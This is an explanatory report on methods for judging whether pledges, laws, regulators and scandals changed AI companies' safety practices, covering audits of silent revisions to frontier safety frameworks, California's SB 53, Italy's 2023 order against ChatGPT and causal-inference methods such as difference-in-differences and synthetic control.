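Wang and colleagues want signatories to disclose what they changed because of a pledge, and they praise a web page where Anthropic matches its practices to its commitments. The page links Anthropic's safety framework to the Seoul pledge, a G7 code of conduct and a separate Seoul business pledge. This makes compliance much easier to check. But because one framework satisfies several pledges, the page does not show which of them, if any, led Anthropic to write it.

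A tracker designed to find out would need more than a column of passes and failures.

| What to record | Error it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| The company's status before talks on the pledge, at signing and every six months afterwards | Crediting the pledge with older measures, or missing ones the company later dropped |
| Separate dates for when a measure took effect and when the company first disclosed it | Treating a new blog post as a new safeguard |
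| Four possible answers: yes, no, unknown and not applicable | Counting silence as failure, or an irrelevant promise as success |
| The users, products and models that the measure covers | Overlooking a change in reach |
| Dates of laws, lawsuits, scandals and other pledges that concern the same measure | Giving one pressure all the credit |
| The same items for similar companies that did not sign | Mistaking an industry trend for an effect of the pledge |
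| The company's existing plans, filed when it signs | Relying on an explanation that the company gives years later |

The most valuable addition, and the hardest to obtain, would be a statement of plans that each company filed on the day it signed. The company would state whether it already had each promised measure in place, had scheduled it or had no plans for it. A company might hide existing plans to appear more responsive later. An auditor could reduce this risk by checking the answers against dated budgets and product plans, and could keep the answers confidential until the measures were released. The government that negotiated the pledge should not be the only one to see the answers, since it also benefits if companies appear to have done and planned little before signing.

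It is too late to collect such plans for the White House pledge, but researchers could still reconstruct part of the baseline. Wang and colleagues have published their sources and a justification for every score. Researchers could search web archives for the earliest evidence of each of the 220 passes that remain after excluding the 36 default passes. Because a practice may be much older than the first document that mentions it, the search would give a minimum for what companies were already doing and a maximum for the number of new measures the pledge could have produced.

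## Audits of safety policy texts and their changelogs

Safety frameworks are easier to date than most safeguards because companies publish them in versions and many of the old versions survive. A score for a framework at one date cannot show what changed. To learn whether a law or pledge altered a company's promises, a researcher has to compare successive versions, then check the differences against the company's own account of them, which is often a changelog.

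### How an audit works

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic audit of this kind and covers the twelve developers that have published a safety framework.

The first step in an audit is to recover every version of a policy. Zhu started with each company's own pages, then used announcement posts and Internet Archive copies, and never assumed that a version existed just because the numbering had a gap. The search found 43 framework files and nine related documents.

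Zhu then computed a hash for each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. A later reader can recompute it to confirm that they have the same file, since companies sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typing errors or links, but Meta's changed which models its framework covered. Version 1.1, published shortly before the Seoul deadline in February 2025, covered models that match or exceed the frontier. By 28 March, Meta had posted a different text under the same number that covered only models that exceed it. The Seoul pledge may deserve some credit for Meta's February framework, but that text was broader than the one in force two months later.

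The third step is to align the commitments. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one, then searched the newer version for commitments with no counterpart. Zhu classified each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or added. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. Rewording alone does not count. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if an edit strengthened it in one respect and weakened it in another.

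Finally, Zhu compared each material change with the company's account. A change counts as announced if someone who read only the account would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent.

| Revision | What changed | What the company told readers | Result |
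|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level. It now allows release with strong enough mitigations. | Its changelog states the change. | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research lost its example of a doubling and its reference period of 2020–2024. | It had "sharpened" its definitions. | Partially announced |
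| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | A promise to keep enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. | Nothing on the subject. | Silent |

This coding takes judgement. Google DeepMind had introduced the doubling with "e.g.", and under Zhu's rules, removing an illustrative example is not a material change. But the same edit also removed the reference period and changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". Under the new wording, a model that could speed up research but had not yet done so would no longer cross the threshold.

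### OpenAI's April 2025 changelog

Zhu calculates two rates for each revision. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partially announced, then:

- strict silent rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient silent rate = S / M

For example, Zhu traced 41 commitments from the December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into the April 2025 revision. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of them, strengthened two and kept nine. It also added ten, so the number of changes, M, is 42. OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partially announced 14 and left ten silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 10 / 42, or 24%.

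OpenAI had included a twelve-item changelog as an appendix. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete, and Zhu's count supports the warning. Besides the clause on outside access, the changelog omits a new footnote under which models derived from a less dangerous model, for example by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

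The changelog does include an unflattering item, though, which is that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI also explained in the body of the framework why it had split its old "model autonomy" category into three.

OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Zhu's count of 30 weakened commitments and two strengthened ones casts doubt on that promise but does not disprove it, because the count gives every change equal weight. One demanding new requirement could matter more than several lost procedural details.

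The framework also contains some evidence of what influenced it. OpenAI gave four reasons for the update, none of them a law or a pledge: more capable models, more frequent releases, a growing number of competitors and greater experience. In footnotes, it added that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. These acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than timing alone, because they connect particular features to particular sources. The Seoul pledge may still have affected OpenAI indirectly, if it led Meta to publish the framework that OpenAI drew on.

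### Results and their limits

Zhu compared 710 commitments across twelve framework revisions, counting a commitment again each time its company revised the framework. Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions.

| Revision | Date of newer version | Material changes | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
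| OpenAI first version to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
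| **All eight** | | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient reading. The other four revisions, all by xAI, contain another 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of any of the four revisions.

Companies weakened commitments far more often than they strengthened them. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. On the strict reading, companies made 70% of the weakenings silently, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

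The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the weakenings. The statistical evidence for the gap is also weaker than it looks, because Zhu's test treats each change as independent, although all the changes in a revision share one account and often the same writers. Counting whole revisions avoids this problem. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. But four of those seven revisions contain four or fewer strengthenings.

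The coding is a larger concern. A Claude model helped with the first pass and repeated it three times as a check, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they almost always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

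The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. But the strict rate depends on how finely the researcher divides the text, and it drops to 49% if each section of a framework counts as one unit. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude, but there is no obvious sign of bias in the model towards the company. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that weaken a commitment falls from 75% to 67%.

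Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. A company may want to hide the parts of its policy that it has loosened, but the people who write the changelog may also just be more interested in the new parts.

Longer accounts were not clearly more complete, though accounts with more items tended to omit less. A redline, or marked-up copy, shows every textual change. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. (The count is seven in Zhu's text but eight in the accompanying list.) For the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries, on the strict reading, did not mention two of them. A redline still does not show which edits matter or whether they tighten or loosen the policy.

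### Finding and dating changes

A researcher who relies on changelogs will miss some changes, and the ones they find will be more favorable than the full set. In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 22% of the material changes to existing commitments strengthened them, compared with 31% of those that companies fully announced. Someone who counted announced changes after a new pledge could therefore credit the pledge with an improvement that was partly due to selective reporting.

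News coverage can suggest the wrong date for a policy change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a planned higher level of safeguards. Obsolete later added that Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, but that a redline linked from the page discussed it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records under 31 March 2025 that the company had decided not to keep a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. A reader relying on the news story might attribute the decision to pressure to launch in May, although Anthropic had changed its policy almost two months earlier.

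The Midas Project uses a dashboard called Watchtower to try to catch changes as they happen. According to Zhu, it logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher says it also tracks violations of the policies. Watchtower is useful for finding and dating individual changes, but it has no defined measure or test of reliability, so it cannot show what share of changes go unannounced.

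Automated archives can date an edit more precisely. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025, so it can usually date a change to within about 12 hours. That is precise enough to rule out a scandal that broke the following day as the cause. However, the collection began six weeks after California enacted SB 53, so it cannot provide a baseline from before the law.

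### Before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The strict rate of silent changes rose from 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 to 67% in the five after.

The two groups contain different companies, so the overall rise does not show that the law failed or made matters worse. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate rose only from 61% to 63%, so most of the overall rise comes from the change in which companies were revising their frameworks.

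SB 53 also lets a developer justify changes to its framework without listing each one, so it could comply fully with the law and still have a high silent rate in the audit. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

### When the wording points to a law

Dates are often consistent with several causes, but a distinctive phrase or number can point to one of them. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to detail how it would comply. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu points out that this promise follows the statute almost word for word. The trigger,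 justification and deadline all match, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is a useful comparison because the same company revised it two months later. Anthropic promises in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. This clause mentions neither a justification nor a 30-day deadline. If the compliance framework had just followed the company's usual wording for updates, the two clauses would probably be more alike. Anthropic also said publicly that the framework would serve as its compliance document for SB 53.

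The law therefore very probably caused this clause, but it is unclear when Anthropic wrote it. Zhu could obtain only the July 2026 version because Anthropic had taken down the three earlier ones. Readers can see the changelog entries for those versions but cannot check them against the texts.

The 30-day deadline probably came from California's SB 53, but the changelog may have come from EU rules. SB 53 does not require a changelog, and Zhu treats Anthropic's promise of one as a voluntary step beyond the statute. However, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must provide a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework. Anthropic said that its framework would also serve "other regulatory requirements", and its changelog uses the term "systemic risk", which comes from the EU's AI Act.

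Wording can also reach a company through an intermediary. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a public-domain template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the EU code. A later version (METR, 2025) marks which passages derive from EU rules and which from SB 53, and includes a changelog section. If two companies copied the same sentence from the template, the law would still be its origin, but the match would not show that each company had responded to the law separately. The template also draws on common elements of existing company policies, so some of its language may have originated with the companies.

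SB 53 drew on company frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) points out, so a general resemblance between the law and a company's policy, such as both calling for risk thresholds, is weak evidence that the law influenced the company. An unusual detail that appears in the law before it appears in the company's policy is much better evidence.

A law can also prompt a company to promise less. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule and still complied. xAI may be a similar case. By June 2026 it had replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general test of whether each "systemic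 risk" is acceptable. That term sounds like EU vocabulary, but xAI did not explain the change.

Even when a law clearly produced a document, it may not have produced the safeguards the document describes. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised a threshold in the framework on 24 July 2026 to align with its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which had taken effect 16 days earlier. SB 53 is probably why the framework exists, but Anthropic's own policy determined this threshold.

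### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause development. No law required this change, and the new wording does not follow that of a statute. The evidence about why Anthropic made the change comes mainly from the company's long public explanation.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models without help from governments or the rest of the industry. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

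Anthropic was in effect attributing its weaker promise to a lack of outside pressure on its competitors. This is plausible, and statements by people at the company support it. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, as saying it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". But these accounts all come from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the retreat as unavoidable, and they do not show that stronger regulation would have led it to keep the commitment.

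The date of Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is less clear than the announcement suggests. The original policy of September 2023 contained a general promise to pause whenever the company's ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Zhu found that version 2.0 replaced this in October 2024 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and that Anthropic's account did not identify the change. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training in some circumstances, which Anthropic dropped in 2026.

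Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another change in version 2.0. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From version 2.0 onwards, it could also do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic made the version 2.0 changes in October 2024, so nothing that happened in the months before February 2026, such as SB 53 taking effect, could explain them. Someone who dated the whole retreat to February 2026 would look for their causes in those later months.

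A long explanation can also omit many changes. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. It did not publish a redline, although it lists one for version 2.2 and for each of versions 3.1 to 3.3. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read. Of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic left radiological and nuclear risks out of the new policy without explaining why.

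Some promises had moved to another document. Version 2.2 contained detailed plans for security audits, including independent tests by expert attackers. Zhu found a shorter passage on security testing in the compliance framework, but Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not connect the two. A researcher who compared only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

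### From policy to product

A safety policy can change while the product stays the same. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, stress that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not lower any of the company's existing protections. Anthropic still promised to maintain the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had been using since May 2025, but it weakened its commitment to introduce stronger ones later. Someone who used the policy to date changes in Claude's safeguards would have recorded a loss in February 2026 that users could not have noticed.

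An edit that adds a permission to a safety policy does not show whether the company acted differently because of it. For example, Meta's framework now allows the company to release a model that tests as high-risk if the mitigations are strong enough. The edit does not show that Meta has released such a model, or that it would have withheld one under the old rule.

A policy's effect on a product may take a long time to appear. Anthropic said it developed its filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its own policy. It published that policy in September 2023 and activated the filters 20 months later. A researcher would have missed the connection by checking only the first six months after publication, or only events in the spring of 2025.

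A company's practice can also become disputed while its policy stays the same. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. An audit of the framework's text would have found no change that week, so it could not have settled whether Google had complied.

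Researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the product did. They can collect it for safeguards that users encounter directly by repeating the same test, as Dai and colleagues did with refusals. To check a promise to evaluate a model before release, they would need dated records of the evaluations.

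## Comparing firms, countries and dates

Repeated tests can show when a product changed. To estimate how much of the change a law, pledge or scandal caused, researchers compare the affected company with firms, countries or periods that the pressure did not reach. The comparison group can differ from the company in many ways, as long as it shows how the company's conduct would have changed without the pressure.

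### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one country passes a law requiring chatbots to refuse requests for threatening letters, and a neighbouring country does not. A tester sends the same 100 requests to the same chatbot from accounts in both countries, once before anyone proposes the law and once after it takes effect.

| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated country (R) | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
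| Unregulated country (U) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

Looking only at the regulated country, an observer would credit the law with 40 points. Comparing the two countries after the law would give 35. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unregulated country from the change in the regulated one:

effect = (R after − R before) − (U after − U before) = (70 − 30) − (35 − 20) = 25 points

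The company was evidently making its chatbot stricter anyway, so the method assumes that refusals in the regulated country would have risen by 15 points without the law. The counterfactual, Y₀, is therefore 45%, and the effect, Y₁ − Y₀, is 25 points.

This is called the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can test it directly because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers usually check whether the two groups were moving together beforehand. In the 33/50 programme, participants were already cutting pollution faster than non-participants. The estimate also depends on whether researchers compare changes in percentage points or in proportion to the starting level. Refusals in the unregulated country rose by 15 points, which was 75% of their original level. If refusals in the regulated country would have grown by the same proportion without the law, they would have reached 52.5%,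 and the law's effect would be only 17.5 points.

### Interrupted time series and synthetic control

An interrupted time series requires data from only one country. The researcher takes many measurements before the event, works out the trend, extends it past the event and compares it with what happened. If refusals had been rising by two points a month and then jumped by 25 points in the month of the law, the estimated effect that month would be 23 points. This method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. That is risky for chatbots, because a new model released in the same month could produce the same jump.

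Synthetic control is useful when an event affects one company or country and no single other one closely resembles it. The researcher combines unaffected companies or countries, such as 60% of one country and 40% of another, weighted so that the mixture tracks the affected one before the event. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. For the estimate to be valid, the mixture must match the affected company or country closely before the event, and the match must be one that would have continued if the event hadn't happened. The event must also not affect the companies or countries in the mixture, and they must not go through large upheavals of their own.

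### Two events in one week

No study appears to have used synthetic control on a safeguard at a leading AI company. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) applied the method to a related subject, the behaviour of people who share sexual deepfakes. The difficulties they faced would also affect a study of companies.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The president had already said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single intervention and studied what happened on 4chan and two other forums,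 which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On the two unnamed sites they also counted contributors who posted after two months without posting. For each section devoted to deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections, which they expected the Act to affect much less. On 4chan they used a board for requests, where 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for synthetic explicit images of someone.

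Placebo tests checked whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the affected one. The p-value is the share of all sections, including the affected one, whose gap grew at least as much relative to its earlier size as the affected section's did.

| Section | Outcome | Average weekly gap after 28 April | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |
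| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |

In the first five rows, the deepfake section ranked first in its placebo test. The 4chan result is still weak evidence because, with only ten boards left to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. Users on Website B choose their own labels, so some of the rise in "AI-generated" posts may come from users switching from "Celebrities" or "Fakes".

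The study gives good evidence that deepfake activity did not fall on these forums, but much weaker evidence about the Act's effect. The law may have deterred some people while the closure of MrDeepfakes sent others looking for a new site. If the Act had prevented 300 posts a week on Website A and the closure had brought 1,037, the estimate would still be 737. The Act may also have caused the closure by frightening the service provider, in which case the migration would be an indirect effect of the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say that this link is unconfirmed and that their design cannot isolate the individual effects, but they also write that the Act's passage "caused" the increase on Website B.

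Other events overlap with these two. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, around the 16 March deadline for platforms to assess their risks under the UK's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis from that date, and the average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week. They could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April after a separate incident, and came back three days before the House vote. The outage also affected the comparison boards, but people with requests may have returned faster than other users.

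The comparison sections may also have been affected. If former MrDeepfakes users also posted in a site's other sections, the synthetic control would be too high and the estimate too low. If existing users moved from those sections to the deepfake section, the estimate would be too high.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The evidence is better when a regulator gives one company a dated list of demands and the company meets some of them in only one country, as happened in Italy in 2023. On 20 March, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' billing details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

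Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April for the authority to suspend the ban. These seven covered a notice explaining how OpenAI trained its models on personal data, ways to object to that use and to correct or erase false statements, a privacy link that people would see before signing up, a new legal basis for training on users' data, and an age gate. The other two, a system for verifying ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

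OpenAI wrote to the authority on 28 April to say it had met the first seven, and restored the service that day. It told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, which suggests some of its answers described things it was already doing. The measures did not all reach the same users.

| Measure | What the order required | Where OpenAI applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Age question at registration or next login | An age gate for everyone connecting from Italy | Italy |
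| Age checks by an outside company, Yoti | A plan by 31 May, in operation from 30 September | Italy |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | A tool for people connecting from Italy, at least | Europe |
| Fuller privacy information for users and non-users | A notice on OpenAI's website | Europe, and in some cases elsewhere |
| Switch that turns off chat history and training | An easy way for users in Italy, at least, to object | Worldwide |

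The age checks are the easiest to attribute. ThePrint reported at the time that OpenAI would verify ages at sign-up in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision that summarises the correspondence, records that OpenAI adopted the Yoti system only for users in Italy. OpenAI told the authority about the system on 29 September 2023, a day before the deadline. A general change of policy at OpenAI, or a competitor's new feature, would have given it little reason to check ages in only one country. In effect, this is a difference-in-differences comparison between Italy and other countries, with the same company and product in both.

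The order very probably caused OpenAI to introduce the age gate, but OpenAI's earlier policy shaped whom the gate let through. The authority had asked for a gate that excluded minors based on their declared age. OpenAI barred children under 13 but let those aged 13 to 17 continue if they confirmed that a parent had agreed, a requirement already in its terms of service.

The objection form is harder to attribute. OpenAI likely introduced it to meet an Italian demand but offered it across Europe, so comparing Italy with France would show no difference and suggest that Italy's order had no effect. The same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied in both countries, and France and Spain had begun their own inquiries, so these may also have contributed.

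OpenAI disputed any connection between the order and the chat history switch, which it released to all users on 25 April, two weeks after the conditions and three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said that the switch came from a months-long effort and not from the ban, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023). This is the company's account of its own motives, but two other pieces of evidence weakly support it. Users could already opt out of training through a form, which the law firm Proskauer (2023) had written about in February, five weeks before the ban. And according to the authority's summary, OpenAI cited a form, not the new switch, when it explained how it had met the condition on users' right to object. The order cannot have created the opt-out, though it may have hastened the easier version.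 Comparing users can't test this, because everyone received the switch at once.

Some of the legal work had also begun before the order. OpenAI told the authority that it started documenting its legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and updated its privacy policy on 14 March to mention its "legitimate interests" in developing its services. The authority replied that none of this proved that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT. The January date matters more for attribution because it suggests that OpenAI might have settled on legitimate interest without the order. The order is more likely to have led OpenAI to provide information for people who had never used ChatGPT, because the authority found no such information in the March policy.

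For the information campaign, OpenAI gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and proposed a video, but the authority objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it first, as the order required. In its November 2024 decision, the authority included this among OpenAI's violations, fined the company €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. The judge held that Italy should have handed the case to the Irish authority in February 2024, when that authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, calls the reasoning unpersuasive and questions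 whether Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. According to the Garante Privacy website, the authority has temporarily removed the decision.

The judgment does not weaken the case for crediting the 2023 order with the age checks. OpenAI had introduced them more than two years before the judgment, under an order that this lawsuit did not challenge, and pressure can change a company's conduct even if a court later finds fault with the penalty. But the 2024 decision never forced OpenAI to run a new campaign, because OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended that obligation and the judgment then removed it.

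### Why such comparisons are rare

Few AI safeguards leave evidence as clear as Italy's age checks, partly because there are so few companies to compare. If a new law covered only one of the twelve developers with a safety framework, a placebo test could not give a p-value below 1/12, or about 8%, however large the effect. In practice, a law such as SB 53 covers most of the large developers at once, and the remaining companies are poor comparisons because they are smaller or based in China.

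Companies also tend to release the same model everywhere, so if a developer trains a model to refuse a request, it will refuse in unregulated countries too. Safeguards outside the model, such as age checks, are easier to limit by location. For example, xAI blocked some of Grok's image functions by country in January 2026. But maintaining several versions costs money, so a company may prefer to apply the strictest country's rule to everyone.

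When a rule changes conduct outside its own territory, researchers call the effect spillover. It makes difference-in-differences misleading because the comparison group has received some of the treatment. In the invented example, suppose the law caused 10 points of the 15-point rise in refusals in the unregulated country. Without the law, refusals would have risen by 5 points in either country, so its true effect in the regulated country was 35 points. The formula gives 25 and leaves out the 10-point effect in the unregulated country. If the company had applied the law identically everywhere, the formula could give zero even though the law had changed the product for every user.

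*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that companies changed privacy policies, app permissions and cookies well beyond Europe after the GDPR took effect. One of those studies found that the law affected tracking on American websites about as much as on European ones. A researcher who used American sites as the unaffected comparison group would have concluded that the GDPR had very little effect on tracking.

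The effects of a scandal spread in a similar way. When a lawsuit blames one company's chatbot for a death, competitors read the news and may add the same safeguard. Comparing them with the sued company then hides the lawsuit's influence on the whole industry, because they look like companies that would have added the safeguard anyway.

When a company prepares for a law early, the law's effect begins before its official date. Civitai, a platform for sharing image-generation models, changed its content policy on 23 April 2025, five days before the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro regard this as preparation for closer scrutiny. A study that began on the day of the vote would count the new policy as part of Civitai's baseline. Starting the study earlier avoids that mistake but includes more events that could have caused the change. Civitai paused credit card payments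 that May, so pressure from payment companies could also explain its stricter rules.

The most basic problem is a lack of data. All these methods need the same outcome measured in the same way before and after the event, for the affected group and usually for a comparison group. Such data existed for the 33/50 programme, but for AI safeguards each company chooses its own tests and changes them between models, and most independent monitoring began in 2025 or later. To measure the next law's effect, a tester would have to start sending requests from several countries before legislators propose it.

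### What surveys add

Researchers can survey people inside companies about how a law affected their work. Ayalon and colleagues questioned 156 software developers in the United States between March and June 2020, about two years after the GDPR took effect. The developers rated how much the law mattered at work, how seriously their employer took privacy, their own attitudes, and how often they used particular privacy practices, such as restricting access to personal data.

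Developers who saw the GDPR as more important reported using more of these practices. The standardised coefficient was 0.695, so a difference of one standard deviation in perceived importance went with a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in practices, holding the model's other variables constant. Perceived importance was also linked to practices indirectly. It was associated with a more privacy-minded workplace (0.456), which was associated with stronger personal attitudes (0.414), which were associated with more practices (0.353). Multiplying these three coefficients gives a weaker, indirect association of 0.067. The workplace had no significant direct link with practices.

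This suggests how a law might influence engineers, which a comparison of countries cannot show, but it is much weaker evidence that the law changed what they did. Ayalon and colleagues surveyed everyone once, after the GDPR was in force, so they have no record of anyone's earlier practices. A developer who builds hospital software may have restricted access to personal data for years and also follow privacy law closely. She would score high on both measures even if the GDPR had changed nothing in her work. Surveying the same developers before and after the law took effect would show whether their practices had changed, so lasting differences between developers would not be mistaken for change. Any change could still be part of a general trend rather than an effect of the law.

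Part of the correlation may also come from asking about similar things twice. One statement about the GDPR's importance was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information", and the 55% who agreed were already reporting a change in practice. The respondents also described their own behaviour, which Ayalon and colleagues caution may differ from what they built.

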